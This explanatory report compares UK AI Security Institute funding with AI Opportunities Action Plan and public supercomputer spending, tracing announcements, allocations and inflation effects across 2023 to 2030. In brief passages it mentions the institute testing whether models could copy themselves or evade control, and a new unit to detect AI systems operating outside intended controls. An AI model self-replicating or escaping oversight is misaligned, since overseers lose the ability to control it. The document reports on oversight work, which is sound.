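# UK AI Security Institute funding compared with the AI Opportunities Action Plan and public compute commitments

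## The institute, the Action Plan and how UK public spending is announced

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Since January 2025 the government has also run the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a much larger programme to build up AI in the UK, which pays for supercomputers, encourages data-centre building and puts public money into AI companies. The two budgets are hard to compare directly because ministers state the sums over different periods and with different qualifiers, and because part of the institute's money falls within the larger programme.

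The AI Security Institute mainly examines leading AI systems before and after companies release them. Its research questions include how far AI can help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also advises policymakers in the UK and allied countries, gives grants to outside researchers and publishes testing software. It has more than 100 technical staff and reports funding of £66 million a year. Its predecessor was the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then in charge of AI policy.

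The Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, whom the Labour government commissioned within days of winning the July 2024 election. Ministers published their reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025 and accepted the recommendations, a few of them only in part. The recommendations cover computing power, data, skills, the use of AI in public services and support for British AI firms. Recommendation 23 is to keep funding and expanding the institute, so the institute's money can be included in Action Plan totals. In June 2025, the government gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Comparing the £2 billion with the institute's budget therefore requires subtracting the £240 million from the £2 billion first.

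The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers that UK researchers and small firms can use. Its first machines were Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The Action Plan aims to expand its capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. That target is for computing power, or compute, rather than spending, and because newer chips do more work per pound, twenty times the capacity need not cost twenty times as much. In its reply to Clifford, the government listed Archer2, a general science supercomputer in Edinburgh, separately from AIRR, so a total for "compute" can be larger than a total for AIRR. The institute has priority access to the public machines, so some of the compute budget supports safety research without passing through the institute's accounts.

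An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government offers data-centre developers better access to electricity and help with planning permission. Companies provide most of the investment. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone. It looked for a private partner to build a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. By January 2026 the government had designated five zones, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan's first year.

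The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies and helps them grow. DSIT established it in November 2025 with "up to £500 million", and ministers also call its investment money the Sovereign AI Fund. It is meant to work like a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, but it can also find customers for them. The UK government opened a scheme that pays firms to develop products for public bodies with a press release of 31 August 2026, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. One of the scheme's first four contests, in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology to manage the risks of AI agents, so some of the growth money pays for security work.

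### From press release to spending

The British government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so "2026-27" means the year that began on 1 April 2026. Public money passes through several stages before anyone spends it, and each stage has its own documents and figures.

Most sums first become public in an announcement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October 2026, previewed the AI measures in the Budget four days later. An announcement commits ministers politically but does not authorise spending. The same money may appear again in the Budget and in departments' later press releases, so a reader who adds up press releases may count it more than once. Official summaries can also lead to this mistake. In the January 2026 progress report, the Prime Minister's foreword described £2 billion for expanding compute alone, whereas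 the £2 billion reported by Civil Service World covered the whole Action Plan, including the institute. Either these are two separate sums of the same size or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

The Treasury, the finance ministry headed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, sets spending limits. A Spending Review sets each ministry's limits and priorities for several years ahead (Lempriere and Gabbatiss, *UK spending review 2025*, 2025). A Budget is the Chancellor's regular statement on tax, borrowing and spending, and it can add to those limits between reviews. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. For research and capital spending, the review period is the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The next review had not yet taken place when HM Treasury published *Budget 2026* (2026) on 28 October 2026.

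Day-to-day spending, which official papers call "resource" spending, covers salaries, rent and other running costs. Capital spending pays for assets that last, such as buildings and supercomputers, and British budgets also count most research and development as capital. Including research has a large effect on the figures. For 2026-27, DSIT had a capital budget of £15.2 billion and a day-to-day budget of £0.9 billion, and £9.3 billion of the capital was for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. The two categories therefore don't reliably separate compute funding from the institute's funding, because the institute does research and its money could count as capital even where it pays wages.

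Within its spending limits, a department decides how much to give each body or programme each year, and this planned amount is called the allocation. Parliament approves the department's totals through documents called Estimates. The Main Estimates come near the start of the financial year, and the Supplementary Estimates revise them towards the end. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Estimates 2025-26* (2026) went to the House of Commons on 10 February 2026, seven weeks before the year closed. The categories in these papers are broad. DSIT's table of day-to-day spending for 2026-27 has five lines, including "core admin costs", but none for the institute, so a figure for the institute's allocation has to come from another source.

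Departments can also move money between themselves, which the Treasury calls a budget cover transfer. For 2026-27, the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments, expected a £10 million transfer from the Foreign Office towards the costs of a G7/G20 presidency. Such a transfer adds no new money to government budgets overall, but anyone who sees only the receiving department's figures could mistake it for growth.

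Outturn is the money a body actually spent. Departments report it in their annual accounts after the year ends, and it can fall short of the allocation if hiring is slow or a building contract is delayed. No outturn exists yet for most of the review period, so a comparison that runs to 2029-30 mostly compares planned spending.

All these figures are normally in cash terms, which means they are not adjusted for inflation as real-terms figures are. If a body receives £50 million every year while prices rise by 3% a year, after two years its £50 million buys what £47.1 million bought at the start. That is a real-terms cut of nearly 6%, which the cash figures do not show.

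When an announcement promises "up to" a sum, that sum is a maximum, and actual spending may be lower. Suppose a ministry offers up to £50 million to firms that make flood sensors, few firms apply, and it pays out £18 million. The announcement was accurate, but a table that listed £50 million as spending would overstate it by £32 million. The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million is a maximum of this kind. So is the "up to £200 million" in AI model credits promised to a new biosecurity laboratory in the October 2026 announcement. Those credits are not public money, because two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are to supply them.

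"Over" has two meanings in funding announcements. "Over £100 million" means more than £100 million, which gives a minimum but not the exact sum, while "£80 million over four years" gives the period the money covers. Suppose a flood laboratory has £80 million over four years and a weather laboratory has £20 million a year. A headline that compares 80 with 20 makes the flood laboratory look four times as well funded, though on average both receive the same amount each year. The flood laboratory's funding can also vary from year to year. It might get £5 million in the first year and £35 million in the last.

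"Additional" is the hardest of these words to check because it depends on a starting point that announcements often leave out. Suppose a laboratory has £30 million a year for three years, or £90 million in all, and a minister announces an additional £15 million. If the money comes on top of the existing plan, the total rises to £105 million. If it is additional to what the laboratory had before the last Spending Review, it may already be part of the £90 million, in which case the total has not changed. The October 2026 announcement promised the institute "an additional £120 million" in a sentence that gives neither the starting figure nor the years.

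### Governments and departments, 2023 to 2026

- April 2023: Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announces the Taskforce.
- November 2023: the AI Safety Institute replaces the Taskforce.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election. Keir Starmer becomes Prime Minister and Rachel Reeves Chancellor.
- 13 January 2025: the government publishes the Action Plan.
- February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
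- 11 June 2025: Reeves delivers the Spending Review.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham replaces Starmer, and John Healey replaces Reeves.
- 28 October 2026: Healey delivers the Budget.

Labour changed prime minister in July 2026 without a general election. Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, reported that Starmer had announced in June that he would resign, that Burnham succeeded him as party leader on Friday 17 July, and that the King asked Burnham to form a government the following Monday. Burnham appointed Healey as Chancellor within hours, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Reeves had been Chancellor throughout Starmer's time in office, so the Spending Review limits are hers and the October 2026 additions are Healey's.

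Burnham also abolished DSIT, then about three and a half years old, on his first day. Kattel (2026), in *The Moving Ministry*, notes that a British prime minister can easily create, rename or close a ministry, while some continental governments need changes in law that may take years. DSIT's science and innovation work went to the former Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) and had a web page under its new name that same evening. Government papers from before 20 July 2026 that name DSIT are correct for their date, as are later ones that name the new business department.

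The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced the transfer of responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the department's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because that office is a new unit combining the Prime Minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. It also contains a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.

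Later evidence also indicates that the institute has left DSIT. Three ministers set out the division of DSIT in a letter of 8 September, published in the correspondence on the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) page. According to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), the letter put the institute in the Prime Minister's office. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November, above an out-of-date footer that still placed the institute in DSIT.

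It is a little less certain which department holds the institute's budget. The July announcements cover responsibility for the institute but give no date for moving its budget. DSIT drew up its Main Estimate for 2026-27 before the change, so the institute's funding for that year started out in DSIT's budget. A transfer to the Cabinet Office would normally appear in the Supplementary Estimates, which were last published in February. The Cabinet Office is therefore answerable for the institute in 2026-27, but the published budget tables may not show this until early 2027. Funding for earlier years is recorded in DSIT's accounts.

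Responsibility for most of the Action Plan and public compute has moved to the business department, which Koopman reports now controls AI growth, investment and infrastructure. Until July 2026 one secretary of state was responsible for both the supercomputers and the institute, and could in principle have argued for moving money from one to the other within a single budget. That money would now have to move between two departments, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both.

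## How to establish what the institute received each year

The institute is part of a ministry, so its funding has to be traced through the papers of its parent department, DSIT. The earliest firm annual figure is for 2025-26, when DSIT budgeted £66 million for the institute and later raised this to £69 million. For the two years before that, the best evidence is an announcement of £100 million with no end date. For the four years after, DSIT planned £60 million a year, and the Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026.

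The figures in the table below come from six government documents. The first is the UK government's press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the policy paper that founded the institute in November 2023, contains a promise about later years. DSIT (2025) published its research budgets up to 2029-30 on 30 October 2025, along with a press release, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum for MPs from February 2026, revised the figure for one year. The last is HM Treasury's announcement of 24 October 2026. An empty cell means none of the six gives a usable figure.

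| Financial year | Announced | Allocated | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | £100m with no end date: UK government, April 2023 | | |
| 2024-25 | | | |
| 2025-26 | The 2024-25 amount again, with no sum: DSIT, November 2023 | £66m: DSIT, October 2025. Revised to £69.0m: DSIT, February 2026 | |
| 2026-27 | Part of £240m over four years: DSIT, October 2025 | £60m: DSIT, October 2025 | |
| 2027-28 | Part of the same £240m: DSIT | £60m: DSIT | |
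| 2028-29 | Part of the same £240m: DSIT | £60m: DSIT | |
| 2029-30 | Part of the same £240m: DSIT | £60m: DSIT | |
| No year given | An additional £120m: HM Treasury, October 2026 | | |

Adding the "announced" and "allocated" columns would count the same money twice, because each £60 million allocation is a quarter of the announced £240 million. The "spent" column is empty because the six documents contain only promises and plans for the institute, apart from a nil for 2024-25. That nil is misleading and results from how DSIT classified the spending.

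### The £100 million of April 2023

Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £100 million as start-up funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. The government said the Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", meaning the equipment such models need and purchases of AI for public services. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted the models to be safe and reliable, but their main aims were to build national capability and spread the use of AI across the economy. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for compute.

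In April 2023, the £100 million was more like today's Action Plan spending than the institute's budget. A comparison that counts all of it as safety funding from the first day misstates what ministers announced.

The emphasis changed within eight weeks. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair and made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international AI safety summit that autumn. Ministers still described the same £100 million as a way to seize the opportunities of AI as well as to make AI safer, so the June release did not formally reassign the funds.

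The Taskforce's progress reports give a better idea of what it did with the money. According to *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the Taskforce appointed an advisory board from AI research and national security. It also formed partnerships with organisations that test AI models or study their dangers, including ARC Evals, Redwood Research and RAND. By the second report, the Taskforce had tripled its technical research team and recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI (techUK, 2024). It had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Apart from the help with Isambard-AI, this was the work of a safety research body, and none of it was procurement for public services.

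In November 2023 DSIT stated that the new institute would take over the Taskforce's safety research and model testing. The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's own AI capability, would stay with policy teams in the department. DSIT did not explain how much of the £100 million went with each job, but in the same paper it cited the whole sum as evidence that the UK was providing more money for AI safety than any other country. Donelan repeated the claim that the UK led the world in safety investment several times to MPs the following month, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

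The safest reading is therefore that the April 2023 announcement provided at most £100 million for safety work, and less if the public-sector and capability teams kept a share.

DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the department's cost for the summit at £27.7 million in 2023-24, but DSIT did not identify the budget that paid for it. If the Taskforce paid from its £100 million, £72.3 million was left for everything else. The summit helped to secure agreements on testing models before release, but it was a diplomatic event, so its cost should stay out of the institute's total unless DSIT shows that the Taskforce paid.

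The April announcement also left out the period that the £100 million would cover. The November paper refers to the Taskforce's funding for 2024-25, so the money must have run into a second financial year. An even split would give £50 million a year, but spending was probably lower at first because the team was small. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. If each cost £150,000 a year in pay and overheads, together they would cost about £4.5 million. Contractors, computing and support staff would add to that, but it is hard to see how the Taskforce could have spent £50 million on safety research by March 2024. This inference from staff numbers is too weak to justify a figure in the table.

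### What ministers promised in November 2023

In the November 2023 paper, DSIT gave no sum but committed the government to keep paying the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute showed that it still needed that level of public money.

Without the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding figure, readers cannot tell whether the government has kept its promise. If the figure was £50 million, the later allocation of £60 million a year exceeds the promise by £10 million a year in cash terms. If it was £75 million, the allocation falls £15 million a year short. The promise also did not cover inflation, so the government could have kept it exactly while the institute's budget shrank in real terms every year until 2030.

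The November 2023 paper does not support the claim that ministers once guaranteed the institute £100 million a year, because it mentions £100 million only as the initial investment in the Taskforce. A reader who takes that figure as the annual amount for the rest of the decade would infer a commitment of more than £500 million that DSIT never made.

### Why 2023-24 and 2024-25 are missing from the accounts

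At the December 2023 hearing, Graham Stringer MP asked what percentage of DSIT's resources went to AI. Sarah Munby, then the department's most senior official, said that about 120 of its staff, out of a little over 2,000, worked in dedicated AI teams. That count covered all the department's AI teams, and neither Munby nor Donelan gave a budget for the institute. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute was "part of the Department", which explains why its costs could be included under broader headings and not shown separately.

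The February 2026 memorandum compares DSIT's research budget for 2025-26 with actual spending in 2024-25, body by body, but it does not fill the gap for the institute. The institute's line rises by £69 million, or 100%, from zero. DSIT explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26" and therefore had no research spending to record in 2024-25.

That explanation cannot be literally true. DSIT itself founded the institute in November 2023, and the institute was testing models and employing researchers throughout 2024-25. Most likely, DSIT gave the institute a separate line in its research budget in April 2025 and had recorded the earlier costs elsewhere, although in the November 2023 paper DSIT planned to fund the institute from the government's research and development budget from the start. In its Estimates, DSIT puts spending on AI under a heading that also covers broadband,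 the regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. For 2025-26 that heading included £108.4 million of day-to-day spending and £238.3 million of capital, far too much to use as an estimate of the institute's funding.

The memorandum shows nil for 2024-25 because of how the funding was classified, so that cell is empty in the table. The memorandum is not evidence that the institute's funding began, or doubled, in 2025-26.

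For 2025-26, the memorandum raised the institute's budget by 4.5%, from £66 million to £69.0 million. The new figure is still a budget, because DSIT's accounting officer signed the memorandum on 2 February, two months before the year ended. DSIT also warned that its research spending table was background information for the select committee and "does not represent a firm spending commitment". Still, £69.0 million is the latest official estimate of what the institute would cost that year, but £66 million is the right starting point for comparisons within the October 2025 table.

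The next place to look for actual spending is DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025-26, published on 14 July 2026. In the overview, DSIT's permanent secretary reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, but he did not give the cost. If the next memorandum, expected in early 2027, follows the same format as the last, it will compare each research body's 2026-27 budget with its final spending in 2025-26. By then, the institute's figures could be in the Cabinet Office's papers instead. Reorganisation may delay these figures. Computer Weekly reported that peers asked in the House of Lords what would happen to science and technology funding while the new business department was being set up. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that changes of this kind take 12 months and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

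A written parliamentary question or a freedom of information request could settle the earlier years more directly. The request about the summit succeeded because it was limited to the cost of one event. For the institute, it would be useful to ask for the budget and actual spending separately for each year from 2023-24, including figures for its predecessor, the Taskforce. It would also be useful to ask whether the figures include grants, the summit and the two Taskforce functions that stayed in the department, because without this information even an accurate answer could be impossible to compare with the £66 million.

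### The October 2025 research budgets

In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave the institute £240 million as part of the money for the Action Plan. In October, DSIT allocated this as £60 million for each of the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. A footnote to the institute's line in the budget table describes this as "planned activity to maintain current operations". The same table lists the institute's 2025-26 budget as £66 million.

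The fall from £66 million to £60 million is a cash cut of 9.1%, or 13% from the revised £69.0 million. DSIT did not explain how the institute would maintain its operations on less money. The 2025-26 budget may have included one-off costs, such as equipment or a round of grants. Otherwise, the institute would have to find savings or do less.

After 2026-27 the allocation stays flat while prices rise. At 2% inflation, prices would grow by 8.2% between 2025-26 and 2029-30 (1.02⁴ = 1.082). Dividing the institute's 2029-30 budget of £60 million by 1.082 gives £55.4 million in 2025-26 prices, which is 16% less than its £66 million budget for 2025-26. At 3% inflation the fall would be 19%. Official papers normally make this adjustment with the GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy, and anyone repeating the calculation should use its latest published values instead of the round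 2%. The deflator may understate the rise in the institute's own costs if the pay of AI specialists rises faster than prices in general.

At 2% inflation, keeping the institute's funding at £66 million a year in 2025-26 prices would cost about £277 million over the four years, about £37 million more than the £240 million allocated.

Other bodies in the same table did better. Funding grows fastest for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which DSIT set up to pay for ambitious, high-risk research.

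| £ million | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2029-30 | Change in cash, 2025-26 to 2029-30 | Same change at 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9% | −16% |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117% | +101% |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,986 | +13% | +5% |

ARIA had just under three times the institute's budget in 2025-26 and would have nearly seven times as much in 2029-30. In a footnote, DSIT undertook to look for chances to raise ARIA's allocation in any year if good investments came up, whereas the institute's footnote is about maintaining what it already does. Of the nine lines in the table, only the institute's budget and the UK's contribution to European Union research programmes are lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The EU contribution falls mainly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down and because DSIT assumes a correction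 to the UK's payments.

The table makes the comparison with UKRI look clearer than it is. The £8,811 million for 2025-26 excludes some programmes that UKRI manages for DSIT, but the figures for later years include work of that kind. DSIT's February memorandum puts UKRI's 2025-26 budget at £9,221 million with such programmes included. Measured from that figure, UKRI gets almost no cash increase in 2026-27, and at 2% inflation its budget is worth about the same in 2029-30 as in 2025-26. The two totals may still not match exactly, because UKRI also took over money from the European guarantee scheme during the year. The sound conclusion is that DSIT roughly protected its largest research funder from inflation, or did slightly better, but did not protect the institute.

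None of this appeared in the press release. DSIT announced a "funding boost" and a real-terms rise for research as a whole. It said ARIA's funding would grow from £220 million to £400 million a year, but listed £240 million for the institute without a yearly breakdown or the previous budget. The claim of an overall real-terms rise was correct, but the institute accounts for only about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion in the table, so a cut to its budget barely affects the total.

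The allocations could also change. DSIT planned to move money between years when projects ran late, reuse unspent programme money, and stop funding work with poor results. It described the figures as a guide that would not necessarily match actual spending. Even a small transfer matters to an organisation of the institute's size. The £3 million that DSIT added in 2025-26 would be negligible in UKRI's budget, but it would cover half of the institute's cut from £66 million to £60 million for one year.

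The AI Security Institute's website still advertises funding of £66 million "per financial year". That matches the original budget for 2025-26 and is higher than the £60 million DSIT planned for 2026-27. The page also describes the institute as part of DSIT, so its text probably dates from before the July 2026 changes. The figure should not count as evidence of a budget for 2026-27 or later.

### The additional £120 million

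In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. This changes the direction of the institute's funding, but the size of the annual increase depends on how many years the money covers. HM Treasury gave no annual rate for the institute, although the same announcement included £10 million per year for work on how AI will affect jobs. Readers can check the period in the "Policy Decisions" chapter of HM Treasury's main Budget document of 28 October.

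The funding period is unconfirmed, so any annual budget for the institute depends on an assumption about which years it covers. The table below shows the budget under three possible periods, assuming that "additional" means on top of the £240 million and that the new money is divided evenly between the years. This is the natural reading of "additional" because DSIT had published the £240 million plan a year earlier.

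| Years that the £120m covers | Extra per year | Annual budget | 2029-30 budget in 2025-26 prices, at 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30m | £90m | £83m |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40m | £60m in 2026-27, then £100m | £92m |
| 2027-28 to 2031-32 | £24m | £60m in 2026-27, then £84m | £78m |

The first assumption follows the review period, but the institute would have to spend an extra £30 million in the five months between the Budget and the end of March 2027. The second is more practical because it gives the institute time to hire people and sign contracts. Under both, the total for the review period rises from £240 million to £360 million. The third assumption follows the Budget's economic forecast, which runs to 2031-32. It would raise the total for the review period to only £312 million, and the other £48 million would arrive after 2029-30, in years for which the institute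 has no basic allocation yet.

Under all three assumptions, the institute's budget is 18% to 40% higher in 2029-30 than in 2025-26 after inflation. The £120 million is more than three times the £37 million the institute needed to keep pace with prices. Descriptions of the institute as facing a real-terms cut were accurate from October 2025 until October 2026 but are now out of date for the review period as a whole. The institute may still face a real-terms cut in 2026-27 if none of the new money arrives before April 2027.

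Ministers could also divide the £120 million unevenly, putting most of it into one or two years, for example to pay for computing equipment, and then letting the budget drop back towards £60 million. The total would be the same, but the institute could not safely use such short-term money to hire permanent staff.

The Budget also included other security measures that are easy to confuse with the institute's funding. In a Budget-day report for City AM, Koopman listed the £120 million separately from £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit's work is close to the institute's research on how AI could escape human control, but its £40 million does not belong in the institute's total. Neither does the £165 million for biosecurity or the £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses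 in computer systems.

### Whether grants are inside the budget

The institute also runs grant schemes for outside researchers, which create another risk of counting money twice. If the institute pays for the grants from its annual budget, they are already included in the £66 million. If another public body pays, they are government spending on AI safety outside that budget. Money from companies or charities is not public spending.

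The first large scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants programme, for research on protecting society from the wider effects of AI. Ministers promised £8.5 million for it in May 2024, in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first phase offered £4 million to about 20 projects. The institute was to deliver the scheme but launched it in partnership with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, so some of the £8.5 million may be in UKRI's budget.

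The Challenge Fund followed in 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put it at £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project, enough for at least 25 projects. The UK government wanted research on AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy networks, and on ways for people to monitor AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. The institute leads the fund, so the £5 million presumably comes from its own budget.

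The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to support research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its outside backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic, so the project's headline total cannot be counted as British public spending. Only the institute's own contribution could be part of its annual budget.

The AI Security Institute describes "mobilizing" more than £15 million in grants on its website, which could include partners' money as well as its own. It is best to treat the grants as part of the annual budget rather than add them to it. Even if another public body paid for £15 million of grants, the omission would be less than 5% of the £306 million that DSIT originally planned for the institute from 2025-26 to 2029-30. Uncertainty over which years the £120 million covers has a larger effect, changing the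 total for the review period by £48 million.

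## How to establish what was committed to public compute

Between March 2023 and July 2025, British ministers promised about £3.5 billion for public supercomputers. They cancelled £1.3 billion of that in August 2024, and the AI machines that had opened by December 2026 cost a little under £300 million. Most of the remainder is part of a plan to spend up to £2 billion by 2030. Adding up the announcements would therefore badly overstate what the public has bought. A reader can avoid this by recording, for each pledge, whether ministers have only promised the money, cancelled it, signed a contract or switched on a machine.

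### The first £1.5 billion

In the March 2023 Budget, the Conservative Chancellor Jeremy Hunt promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. An exascale computer can do at least a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaFLOPS. The usual test uses 64-bit numbers, which are precise enough to simulate weather or airflow over a wing. In October 2023 ministers chose the University of Edinburgh as the site and said the machine would be 50 times as powerful as Archer2, the national supercomputer already there.

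At the AI safety summit that November, the government raised its investment in AIRR from £100 million to £300 million. Three weeks later, in the Autumn Statement, Hunt added £500 million for AI computing over the next two financial years and put the total for compute at more than £1.5 billion.

These sums add up to £1.6 billion if AIRR's first £100 million came out of the £900 million announced in March. That would leave £800 million for the exascale machine, plus the £300 million for AIRR and the other £500 million. This split is an inference from the announcements, but press reports of the later cancellation also put the exascale machine at £800 million. Adding the full £900 million to the £300 million and £500 million would count AIRR's first £100 million twice.

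### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The 2023 pledges produced two working supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, for which ministers announced £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened in full in July 2025. Dawn in Cambridge is much smaller, with just over 1,000 Intel graphics processors (the type of chip that does most AI computing), and began operating more than a year earlier.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the first stage of AIRR, made up of Isambard-AI and Dawn, at £250 million. Subtracting Isambard-AI's £225 million leaves £25 million, but that is not a reliable price for Dawn because the two totals may cover different costs. The £250 million is the better figure to compare with the institute's budget.

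The consultants London Economics evaluated this stage for the business department. According to Salmon, they called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with other government infrastructure, which usually takes years. Researchers at 43 British universities used the machines for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said their access had led to an innovation or a new product or service. That last result is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because it comes from a survey of people who had received free computing time. There is much stronger evidence that the machines exist, work and have users.

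In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn the 92nd. A year later they had fallen to 15th and 117th because other owners had installed faster machines. A programme has to keep buying machines to hold its rank, which is one reason compute budgets are so much larger than the budgets of research teams.

### The cancellation of August 2024

On 2 August 2024, four weeks after Labour took office, the BBC reported that the new government had shelved £800 million for the exascale machine and £500 million for AIRR. Both sums match the 2023 pledges, since Hunt added £500 million in the Autumn Statement and £800 million remained of the March money after AIRR's first £100 million. Subtracting the shelved £1.3 billion from £1.6 billion leaves £300 million, close to the £250 million cost of AIRR's first stage. The cancellation did not affect Isambard-AI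 or Dawn.

DSIT said it cancelled the projects because the Conservatives had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. Conservatives replied that the money had been available and that Labour chose to cancel the projects. The two parties have argued about the Edinburgh machine ever since.

The budget calendar explains much of this dispute. The last Spending Review before the election, in 2021, set departments' budgets only up to March 2025. Installation at Edinburgh was to begin in 2025, so most of the £800 million fell in years for which no department had a budget yet, and Labour was right in that narrow sense. But the same was true of almost every British building project due to run past March 2025. A new government normally decides which of them to continue at its first Spending Review, but Labour dropped this one before holding its own.

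It is harder to judge whether the £500 million for AIRR was funded, because Hunt had promised it for 2024-25 and 2025-26, and DSIT already had a budget for the first of those years. A pre-election breakdown of DSIT's 2024-25 research budget, with a line for AIRR, would show whether it included any of the money. Without one, it is fair to call the exascale pledge "unfunded", but unproven that the label applies to all of the AIRR pledge.

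The answer to this question matters less than it might seem for a comparison with the institute, because nobody spent the £1.3 billion. Including it in a table would make the gap look far wider than it was. The University of Edinburgh did lose time and risk its own money, because it had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

### The Compute Roadmap's £2 billion

In the June 2025 Spending Review, ten months after the cancellation, Reeves promised "up to £750 million" for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The following month, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) committed "up to £2 billion" to public compute by 2030. That total includes the £750 million and over £1 billion for AIRR, so adding either to it would count the same money twice.

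DSIT divided the programme into two phases, which show roughly where the money goes:

| Phase | Purpose | Planned sum |
|---|---|---|
| From 2025 | New Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750m |
| From 2025 | AIRR | About £250m |
| From 2027 | Further expansion of AIRR | About £750m |
| From 2027 | Software, skills and other support, by subtraction | Up to about £250m |

The last row is what remains of the second phase's "up to £1 billion" after subtracting the AIRR money, and some of it may also go to AIRR. Spending will rise over the period. DSIT expected investment in AIRR to exceed £300 million in 2029, so dividing the £1 billion evenly between the years would overstate spending in the early years.

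The Edinburgh pledge is firmer than its predecessor in that it came from a Spending Review, so the money falls in years for which the department has a budget. But it is slightly smaller, and the machine may be less powerful. DSIT projected that the machine would rank among the world's top five supercomputers of mid-2025. The fifth machine on the June 2025 list ran at about 0.56 exaFLOPS on the standard 64-bit test, so a computer could meet that description and still fall well short of exascale.

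The Roadmap also explains the £2 billion for compute alone that Starmer cited in his foreword to the January 2026 progress report. The Spending Review's "over £2 billion" for the Action Plan comes under a different heading, although the two sums may overlap. Starmer linked the whole £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion of computing power, whereas DSIT linked only the £1 billion for AIRR to that target. The Edinburgh machine will serve general science and is outside AIRR.

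DSIT also guaranteed the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit their own shares of AIRR's capacity. It did not fix the size of either share, so there is no sound way to value the institute's access in pounds and add that value to its budget.

### What "twentyfold" measures

Six months after the government accepted the Action Plan's target of a twentyfold increase, DSIT set the starting point at 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 and the 2030 goal at 420. To meet that goal, the government has to add 399 AI exaFLOPS.

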